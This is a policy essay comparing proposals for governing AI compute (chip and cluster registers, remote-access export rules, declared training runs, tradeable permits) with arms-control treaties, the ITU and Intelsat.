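Large clusters have become easier to find because they draw more power. The paper described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts, and by September 2026 the largest drew 946 megawatts. But a crate of chips is as easy to hide as it was in 2024, and so is a training run among many other workloads in a data center.

Computing power can still be measured, but the result depends on the unit. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter, but twice the total computing power, because the newer chips are faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity measured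 in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A register would therefore have to record each chip's type, and a treaty would have to specify which kind of performance it limits.

Training runs are harder to measure than chips. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

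Sales of AI chips have become less concentrated. Broadcom's shipments in that quarter had as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a standard unit, so a register that covered only Nvidia would miss a great deal. But TSMC manufactures chips for both companies, so its factories remain the best place to start counting.

China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei sells AI chips called Ascend, and in May 2025 the US government warned companies that using some of them could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Sastry and colleagues had already noted that factories might be able to make high-end chips without ASML's most advanced machines, although much less efficiently. If China stayed out of a register, the register's largest uncertainty would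 be the number of chips Chinese factories can produce.

Excludability has held up worst. Whoever has a chip physically controls it, so a government that wants to exclude a user has to persuade or compel the owner, who may prefer to keep the income from that user. The United States has tried to exclude users through export licenses. In November 2026 it began requiring them for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal.

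The US government has been less successful at counting exported chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a worldwide rule on AI chips, which left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licenses. A year later it issued guidance that they did, Quartz (2026) reported. A chip register would have recorded how many chips exporters shipped in the meantime, a number that was unclear by then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

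### Renting chips across a border

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy advanced American chips could rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centers could therefore serve customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a license.

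The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this exemption. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A data center that takes on such customers after the chips arrive needs a license at that point. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one.

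"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. If the chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, its score stays the same, so TPP avoids the problem that numerical precision causes for a limit in FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, 750 chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the European threshold.

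Suppose a company in Singapore owns a data center in Malaysia with 20,000 chips and rents 5,000 of them to the subsidiary of a firm in Beijing. A register of locations would correctly list 20,000 chips in Malaysia, and a register of owners would correctly list the Singaporean company, but neither would show that a Beijing firm was training a model there. When training ends, the firm can copy the model's weights to China over the internet without moving any chips. The new rule does not prevent this. Morrison Foerster notes that it also deletes an export classification for model weights, which was part of the worldwide rule that the government never enforced.

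The Beijing firm could also rent through a reseller in a third country, in which case the operator in Malaysia may see only the reseller's name. The rule covers indirect access and requires careful checks on customers, but the license requirement depends on what the operator or exporter knows. A firm could also split its order, renting 700 chips from each of twenty unrelated data centers. The rule counts data centers together if they are linked to work as a whole, so connecting all twenty for one training run might put them over the limit, but the firm could still use them for separate experiments.

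The government also exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. These can run on the same chips as other AI work, so the operator must know both who its customer is and what the customer is doing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a similar duty for buyers of chips that the United States lets into China, who must vet anyone who might use the chips remotely.

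### A register of chips and clusters

Sastry and colleagues suggest that chipmakers, sellers and resellers report each transfer of an advanced chip to an international ledger. The factory would give every chip an identifier. One option is a physical fingerprint based on tiny irregularities in the chip, which is harder to fake than a printed number. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) proposes registering large clusters instead of single chips. Owners would report each cluster's location and capacity, any change of ownership, who had access to it and for what kind of work. Because the reports would cover users, they could reveal the Beijing firm in the example, provided the owner knew about it.

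The registrar would compare the reports with one another and with what auditors find on site. If a seller reports selling 10,000 chips to a data center and the data center reports receiving 9,000, someone would have to explain the difference.

Chip makers and owners could cheat a registry in several ways. A factory could leave some of the chips it makes, known as "ghost chips", out of its reports. Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely and suggest that instruments on the production line or records of material purchases could expose it. An owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. At a site with 630,000 chips, falsely reporting 5 percent as broken would let the owner secretly sell 31,500, so the registrar would need proof that discarded chips had been destroyed. An owner could also keep each cluster just below the size that requires registration.

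Because chips are interchangeable, even small gaps in a register matter. Leaving out one-twentieth of Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 would miss the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Starting a register late does less harm when computing capacity is growing quickly. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will provide about 38 percent of the total in one year and 15 percent in two, even if none wear out. A register that began with new chips would therefore soon cover most of the world's computing power. But there would still be enough older chips for many large runs, so a strict limit would require tracking them down too.

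Registering computing power would not by itself limit the supply or determine who gets it, and owners would gain little from it. A satellite operator registers so that others will avoid interfering with its signal, but one company's chips do not interfere with another's data center. Governments would have to give owners a reason to register, such as making registration a condition of buying more chips.

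### Declaring a training run in advance

An ITU filing describes a satellite before it exists, and a developer could likewise describe a training run before it starts. The description would give the run's location, number of chips, start and end dates, and expected total number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that developers can calculate that total beforehand.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers start by simply notifying their own government of each frontier training run. Later the government could also require a risk assessment with the notice, and eventually it could require its approval for each run. Belfield expected such rules to concern the five to ten largest companies, each starting a frontier run once or twice a year, so the government might receive only 5 to 20 notices a year.

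The registrar would first check whether the numbers are consistent. A company that owns 5,000 chips of the kind described above can't complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, because at 40 percent utilization it would need almost 16 years. During the run, the registrar could check that no other chips are secretly taking part. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with other work can't reply in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use without learning what it is computing. But the chip may be serving customers, so a missed reply is only a reason to ask questions.

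Developers would be most tempted to lie by declaring too little computing power. One could declare a training run just below the threshold and let it continue past that point, or describe parts of a single run as separate experiments. A satellite operator has less reason to understate its plans, because other operators don't have to protect signals it hasn't declared.

The opposite problem, filing for more training runs than one needs, arises only if the number of runs is limited. When anyone may train a model of any size, a place in the queue is worth nothing, though a government might still declare imaginary runs to impress a rival or to hide a real one among them. If an agreement allowed twenty large runs a year, in order of filing, a developer that planned three would have good reason to file for eight, since it could drop the extra five later and might keep competitors out until then.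 The extra five would be paper training runs, equivalent to the ITU's paper satellites.

Paper runs would be easier to control than paper satellites in some ways. Building and launching a satellite takes years, so the ITU has to allow seven, but a developer that already has its chips could reasonably be required to start within two months or lose its place. The registrar could also demand proof that the developer has enough chips. A company without chips could claim that it will rent them when its turn comes, so the registrar would need to see a signed contract. A deposit that the company forfeits if it doesn't start would further discourage empty claims.

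### Permits that developers can trade

In February 2026, Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed a market in place of a queue. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they use and could trade these permits with each other. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for the number of permits each developer needs, which would be lower for developers with strong safeguards.

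A training run needs enough permits to cover its compute times the multiplier. Suppose one permit covers 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need 450 permits with a multiplier of 1.5 but only 240 with a multiplier of 0.8. The developer would save $210 million by getting the lower multiplier, which gives it a strong commercial reason to invest in safety. It has an equally strong reason to train the model to pass the evaluation or to look for a lenient evaluator.

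The multiplier also makes the cap less firm. If the regulator issues 10,000 permits and every developer lowers its multiplier to 0.5, together they can use 2 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^28. The regulator could issue fewer permits to compensate, but then developers would gain less from improving their safeguards.

Permits for computing power would be easier to trade than orbital slots, because one permit for 10^24 FLOP is as good as another, whereas each slot has different neighbors and covers different customers. But the danger from a given amount of computing power depends on how it is used. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so a carbon regulator needn't care who buys the permits. One training run of 10^27 FLOP, however, will usually produce a much more capable model than any of a thousand runs of 10^24. Trading tends to move permits to whoever can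 pay most, which may well be the company planning the largest run. A market meant to prevent dangerous models would therefore also need a limit on the size of each run. This is less of a problem when the purpose is to save energy, as in the sustainability scheme of *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026).

Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm and that developers may split their work to stay below the threshold. The article relies on random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. In its example, a developer that evades all 450 permits saves $450 million. If auditors catch one evader in ten, the fine has to exceed $4.5 billion to deter evasion. A government could impose such a fine more easily on a company than on another government. Rich developers might also buy permits to keep them from competitors. The regulator could limit this by making permits expire.

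Christoph cites Europe's carbon market as evidence that such a system can recover from a bad start. Regulators handed out too many permits at first and the price collapsed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent since 2005. Subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to that fall.

### Scarcity made on purpose

Demand for chips exceeds supply even though each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Prices ration chips in such a shortage. A company that buys a large batch may leave a competitor waiting, but it doesn't make the competitor's existing chips work any worse, whereas a second radio transmitter on the same frequency interferes with the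 first. Companies therefore don't need a body like the ITU to prevent their chips from interfering with one another.

A compute cap deliberately creates a shortage. *Keep the Future Human*, for instance, calls for a "hard cap" on the computation that goes into a neural network, to prevent runaway superintelligence. A broadcaster has a reason to follow the frequency plan because ignoring it spoils its own signal, whereas a developer that ignores the cap gets a better model. If the cap makes the world safer, the benefit comes later, and the developer shares in it whether or not it complied.

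Tightening a cap on computing power makes evasion more tempting. With fewer permits for sale, each costs more, so a company saves more by evading them. Crowding has the opposite effect on radio users, who have more to lose without a frequency plan as more of them share a band.

Governments could create a physical shortage of computing power by limiting how many chips factories produce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such quotas among the ways to enforce a pause in AI development. A developer couldn't get around a production quota by training a larger model, and inspectors could concentrate on a handful of factories. But chips already sold would keep working, and the richest AI companies could outbid hospitals and universities for new ones.

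## Who must take part and what they get for it

A quota on AI chips would work only if every government with an advanced chip factory accepted it, since one factory outside the agreement could supply anyone who wanted more. The negotiators of the CTBT faced a similar problem with states able to build nuclear weapons, so they required 44 listed states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Thirty-five have done so, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*, and any one of the other nine can keep it from taking effect.

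### The nine states that block the test ban

The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on July 7, 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but this brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not on the list of states that must ratify it first.

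The 44 are the states that were taking part in the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, on June 18, 1996, and appeared on IAEA lists of countries with nuclear reactors. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the talks, explains that the list was a roundabout way of naming eight states, the five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and three with nuclear programs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). In March 1996 British diplomats proposed a formula that covered only the eight, which upset almost everyone. Arab governments didn't want to legitimize Israel's arsenal, India and Israel objected to being singled out, and some of the five recognized powers didn't want to share their special status.

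Britain, Russia and China insisted on binding all eight because they saw the treaty mainly as a way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Most other delegations wanted a more flexible rule. Japan proposed that any 30 ratifications should be enough for the treaty to take effect, and Australia suggested 60. The United States suggested that if the treaty had not taken effect within two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the remaining requirements, provided the five nuclear powers were among them. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking" because any of the five could still prevent the meeting.

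India had warned for months that it would not join without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries that insisted on listing India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". The British government apparently expected Pakistan to sign, knowing that the treaty couldn't bind it before India joined, and India to then give in because it hated to be alone outside the treaty, but neither country signed. An earlier draft had listed the states that hosted certain monitoring stations, and India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network.

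The negotiators may have misjudged how much they had to concede. A former US official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the talks failed, the five nuclear powers should conclude a treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If the memo existed, Russia might have accepted a treaty that didn't depend on India. The US government did not act on it, and the Dutch chairman, who was drafting the compromise text, apparently never learned of it.

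Johnson (2009) calls the entry-into-force rule the treaty's "Achilles heel" in the article *Unfinished Business*. A long list of required states is risky even when each is likely to join. If 44 states each have a 98 percent chance of ratifying, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them ratify is 0.98^44, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 10 percent. A treaty that needs only three states, each with a 95 percent chance, has an 86 percent chance of entering into force. Governments don't decide independently, and in this case their dependence on each other made entry into force harder, because Pakistan was waiting for India.

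The treaty has had some effect in the meantime. The CTBTO's Robert Floyd told the UN General Assembly that countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. The end of the Cold War and the nuclear powers' own moratoria also contributed to this decline. The restraint is fragile, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

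### Treaties that started with fewer states

The test ban of 1963 needed only three ratifications, from the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and took effect within about two months. France and China never joined and continued to test in the air. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout in the Pacific, arguing that so many states had accepted the ban that it also bound countries that had not joined. France ended its atmospheric tests in 1974, before the court had ruled on that argument, and China ended its own in 1980. The three founders lost little by starting without these two countries, because their own arsenals were so much larger.

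A low threshold can also put pressure on governments that hesitate. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect, and by early 1997 it was about to do so without the United States. The Clinton administration told the Senate that Americans would lose important posts and a say in decisions if that happened, and it secured ratification that April. Under the CTBT's rule, a state on the list has no such reason to hurry, because the treaty can't take effect without it.

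Nearly every country belongs to the ITU because entries in its Register protect members' signals, and a government that stayed outside would mostly harm its own broadcasters and satellite operators. The ITU therefore doesn't need a list of essential states. Even the strongest members need the others' consent. When the United States planned a global satellite system in the 1960s, it first had to get radio frequencies reserved for use in space, a decision governments made with one vote each, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

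An AI agreement that limited training would offer no comparable protection to those who joined, so its negotiators would face the same choice as the test-ban negotiators. They could wait for every state that matters to join, or start with a few and tolerate the rest while they remained far behind. Starting with a few is safer if only a few states can train the most advanced models.

### Counting the actors in AI

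The number of actors depends on the stage of the supply chain. In the table below, the figures on chips come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, those on owners and countries from separate Epoch AI datasets, and the count of developers from Belfield.

| Actors | How many, or how concentrated | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of leading AI chips | One company, TSMC, makes almost all of them | 2026 |
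| Chip designers | Nvidia has over 60% of total computing power, and Google and Amazon much of the rest | 2026 |
| Owners of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71% of computing power | End of 2025 |
| Countries with large clusters | The United States has about 75% of cluster performance and China 15% | May 2025 |
| Frontier developers | 5 to 10 | 2024 |
| Holders of open weights | Unknown | |

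Most of these groups are small enough for a regime to list their members. The five large owners' share has also grown since early 2024, when it was 63 percent. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models as of August 2026. These two governments could therefore cover almost all frontier training, provided their companies didn't move it abroad.

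Controlling the chips would require a few more participants, including the Netherlands and Taiwan. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state, so the other participants might have to make a separate arrangement with TSMC or with the authorities in Taipei.

Data centers are more numerous. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but most AI computing happens in far fewer places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power with 86 sites, a number that inspectors could visit. The other 56 percent is in places the database doesn't include, some of them probably much smaller.

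Belfield's figure of 5 to 10 covers only companies that can afford the largest training runs, while Klyman and Piliero describe AI development more broadly, as spread over tens of firms and countries. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power, and grants that the case for focusing on so few companies would weaken if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that. There is some evidence of such a change, as Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But a small model that does well on several benchmarks may still be much weaker overall.

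Nobody can count the people who hold copies of open model weights. Klyman and Piliero point out that many models only one generation behind the most advanced are free to download, and anyone who downloads one can pass it on without telling anybody. AI therefore meets the condition that actors be countable as long as a regime acts on chips, data centers or large training runs, but not once developers publish the weights.

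### Reaching companies through their governments

Most of the countable actors are companies, and companies don't sign treaties. The Radio Regulations deal with this by forbidding a private company to operate a transmitter without a license from its government. The ITU therefore works with about 190 governments and leaves them to control millions of transmitters.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further by making a state responsible for what its companies do in space as if it had done it itself. The state must authorize and continuously supervise their activities. States that launch an object are also liable for damage it causes. In 1978, for example, a Soviet government satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada billed the Soviet Union for part of the cleanup, and the Soviets paid 3 million Canadian dollars. The same liability applies to private satellites,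 so governments have a financial reason to license launches carefully.

Klyman and Piliero propose the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI. They argue that if other countries held China responsible for a catastrophe caused by a Chinese company's system, the Chinese government would have a reason to make its developers more careful. The same would apply to the United States. Each government would license its largest developers and data centers under its own law, and a government that let a company break the agreed rules would itself be in breach.

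The satellite model works only if companies need something that only a government can give them. A satellite operator needs permission to launch and protection for its frequencies. An AI developer needs neither, but governments could make it depend on them by controlling access to chips. Under Belfield's proposal, only companies that accept oversight could acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

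An AI treaty must also make clear which government is responsible for harm. Suppose an American company's subsidiary trains a model in Malaysia, on chips owned by a firm in Singapore, and someone in a fourth country uses it to attack a bank. Space law partly solves this kind of problem. A state is responsible for a launch if it carried out or arranged the launch, or supplied the territory or facility, and an injured country can claim the full damages from any of these states. An AI treaty could likewise make both the developer's home government and the data center's host government responsible. However, proving which model contributed to the attack would be harder than identifying pieces of a satellite.

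Companies may also look for a lenient government. AI developers could set up subsidiaries abroad, much as SpaceX filed for a constellation through Norway. Moving their largest training runs would be harder, because few countries have enough chips and electricity. Making the country that hosts the training responsible as well would partly close this loophole.

Some governments may be too weak to supervise their companies, or too dependent on them. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that AI is shifting economic power, and increasingly political power, from governments to companies. When governments have sued technology companies, the companies' lawyers have outmatched the governments' lawyers. Chesterman also mentions the counterargument that some authoritarian governments use technology companies to strengthen their own power. American export controls are further evidence that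 governments can still overrule chip companies when they choose to. But a government may be less willing to restrain a developer it counts on to win a race with a rival.

### Who decides to release a model

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) warns about concentrated power by comparing the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Heads of companies such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic decide whether to release models that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Gibbons acknowledges that a released model, unlike a launched nuclear weapon, does not kill within half an hour, and that the harm comes later, when other people misuse the model. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed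 countries require more than one person to make the decision.

Gibbons also cites an argument from *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, widely usable technology. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy nuclear agreements for AI. A government keeps its nuclear weapons to itself, while an AI company makes money by giving as many people as possible access to its model.

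A company can release a model by running it on its own servers or by publishing its weights. If the company runs the model itself, it can monitor customers, cut off those who misuse the model and withdraw it altogether. A government can then supervise the company much as it would a satellite operator. If the company publishes the weights, it gives up that control, and supervising it afterwards does little good. A rule requiring a second approval, for instance from a regulator, would therefore matter most for the decision to publish weights.

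### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) divided states into those that had already tested nuclear weapons and those that had not. The first group could keep its weapons but promised not to help others get them. The second group promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, that group would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

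President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's work on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992, and several states with active weapons programs also declined to join. Other incentives strengthened the bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without the bomb. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries agreed not to sell certain nuclear equipment without inspections. Sanctions, and occasionally air strikes, made secret programs riskier.

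India has always regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. In 1996 it complained that the CTBT would likewise let countries that had already tested many designs keep the benefit, while those that had not would fall permanently behind. It therefore proposed that the ban take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Other delegations doubted India's sincerity because it wanted to keep its own nuclear options open, but the complaint was accurate. When the Cold War ended, more than twenty years after the two superpowers had promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, they still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons.

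Despite its unfairness, 191 states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of them had decided that they were better off without the bomb, so they gave up little by joining. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted the bomb more and stayed out. The major nuclear exporters could still offer India and Pakistan one inducement, membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which both wanted. SIPRI's Tariq Rauf complained in 2016 that none of the group's 48 members had made signing the CTBT a condition of entry.

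One objection to the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* is that AI is a general-purpose technology. This would make an unequal bargain harder to sell, because nearly every country wants what advanced AI can do. A country can have hospitals and factories as good as anyone's without nuclear weapons, but perhaps not without advanced AI. Chesterman reports that a UN advisory body found that seven countries took part in all the prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred took part in none. Chesterman adds that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about being left behind.

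People can use an AI model without being able to train one, so the states with frontier developers could offer other states cheap access to models, or guaranteed computing time, in exchange for staying out of frontier training. The recipients wouldn't have to build and launch a satellite first, so this offer might be worth more to them than the ITU's reserved orbital positions, most of which remain unused. But they would depend on suppliers who could cut them off.

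Belfield proposes a version of the NPT that rewards states with access to chips. A state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The offer would appeal to most countries, since few can make such chips, but much less to China, which has its own chip industry. Stanford HAI describes Huawei's share of the world's AI computing power as small but growing, so the offer is likely to become less valuable to China, whose participation matters most after that of the United States.

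### Intelsat and shared ownership

The United States once drew other countries into a joint project by offering them part-ownership of a new technology. The project was the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and in May 1961 he committed the country to a global system.

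AT&T, which handled almost all American international telephone calls, planned its own satellite system. Its satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so customers would have needed expensive ground stations to track them. Since most international calls were between the United States and Europe, AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries. In 1962 Congress instead created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half of it and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

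The American government kept the negotiations out of the UN because it expected developing countries to demand equal votes there and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. In August 1964 it signed interim agreements with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return they received service, a share of the profits, free access to the technology and the right to own their ground stations. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies' prices and quality were competitive.

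Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had just over 60 percent at first, partly because the formula counted long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. The three non-European allies could supply that alone, so European countries could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

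European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. They accepted American control because the interim agreements promised new negotiations later, when they expected to be stronger. The negotiations began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40 percent and gradually took management away from Comsat. They created an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside bodies that weighted votes or seats by members' shares. They also allowed separate regional systems.

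The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Intelsat later faced competition from domestic and regional satellites, and then from fiber-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to seek influence through satellites, and the wealthy members no longer supported the arrangement. They privatized Intelsat in 2001.

### Could Intelsat be a model for AGI?

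Forethought, a research organization, argued in March 2025 that governments should consider Intelsat as a model if they ever decide to build AGI together. AGI would mostly have commercial uses, as satellite communications did. In that respect Intelsat is a closer match than the models people suggest more often, which are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Intelsat is evidence that countries can jointly build a technology of both commercial and strategic importance, and that even a country able to build it alone may gain by including others. Only two years passed between the act of Congress and the first agreements, because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later.

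The voting rules are probably the most useful part, because they gave the United States enough control to join and its allies enough influence to accept that control. Forethought suggests that a few founding members could have full access to the technology, while a larger group could join later with limited access. American allies would have more to bargain with than in 1964, since the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for its AI chips. This might produce fairer terms, but it could also slow the negotiations.

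According to Forethought, AGI would also have much greater military importance than communications satellites, so governments would be more reluctant to share it. Another difference is that governments developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the rockets, whereas private companies own most AI chips and lead AI development. Congress was able to create Comsat before AT&T had a working system, but a joint AGI project would have to buy out, absorb or compete with companies that already have the best models, the staff and most of the chips.

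Forethought doesn't claim that a joint AGI project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. It leaves open who should join, how to share votes and benefits, and how to keep dangerous technology from spreading. The case is reasonable within these limits, but it concerns cooperation among allies. Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union because Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival, did its members no harm. A rival AGI project in China could endanger everyone if its developers lost control of it, and an American-led alliance might make such a project more likely. Forethought accepts that including China could reduce the danger of a race or war, but expects a small group of allies to be much easier to organize.

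The promise that won over the Europeans would also be less convincing for AI. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up control it expected to lose anyway. If each advance in AI helps its owner make the next one, the American lead may grow instead, and by the second negotiation the United States might have no reason to give anything up. Forethought asks whether any mechanism could hold a member to its commitments once it had a decisive advantage, and leaves the question to future research.

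## Breach, withdrawal and revision of the rules

If a party to the CTBT exploded a nuclear device, Article V would let the other members suspend its rights under the treaty, such as its vote. If the breach was serious enough to damage the treaty's purpose, they could recommend collective measures (in practice, sanctions) and refer the case to the United Nations, or the Executive Council could refer it if the matter was urgent. None of this can happen until the treaty is in force.

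### Punishing a nuclear test

After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of its rights and privileges, a light penalty for a government fighting a civil war. The IAEA can't impose penalties itself. Wasil and colleagues explain that it reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize military action. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear program in 2002, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. A state has little reason to comply if the penalty continues either way, and Iran began to exceed the limits after the US sanctions returned.

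The Security Council has sanctioned North Korea repeatedly since its first nuclear test in 2006, even though North Korea never signed the CTBT. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so referring a violation to the Council would be useless against the countries with the largest arsenals. An AI agreement that relied on the Council would have the same weakness, because the two leading AI powers both have vetoes.

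In practice, an informal moratorium restrains the nuclear powers, with each refraining from testing as long as the others also refrain. The United States has a particular interest in the moratorium because it has conducted 1,054 tests, more than half the world's total, and so has the most data and the least to learn. Specialists quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect that if it resumed full testing, other countries would follow to catch up. India and Pakistan, which had less data to protect, both tested in 1998. The United States imposed economic sanctions on them and lifted most of these by the end of 2001. Neither country has tested since 1998, but the sanctions were too brief to explain that on their own.

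### What the ITU can take away

The ITU can't fine a government or shut down a transmitter, but it can delete a network from the Register, after which later filers no longer have to protect it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Radio Frequency Spectrum for Satellite Use* therefore overstates the case when it concludes that countries could use frequencies not allotted to them "without fear of repercussions".

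Its Radio Regulations Board, twelve elected specialists who apply the rules between conferences, uses this power against large countries too. According to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the Bureau asked China for evidence that a satellite network named BLMIT-1 was still operating and sent two reminders. China didn't answer, and in July 2026 the Board ordered the deletion. At the same meeting it refused Australia's request for two more years to bring a satellite into use, because the operator had knowingly taken a risk by choosing a complex new design.

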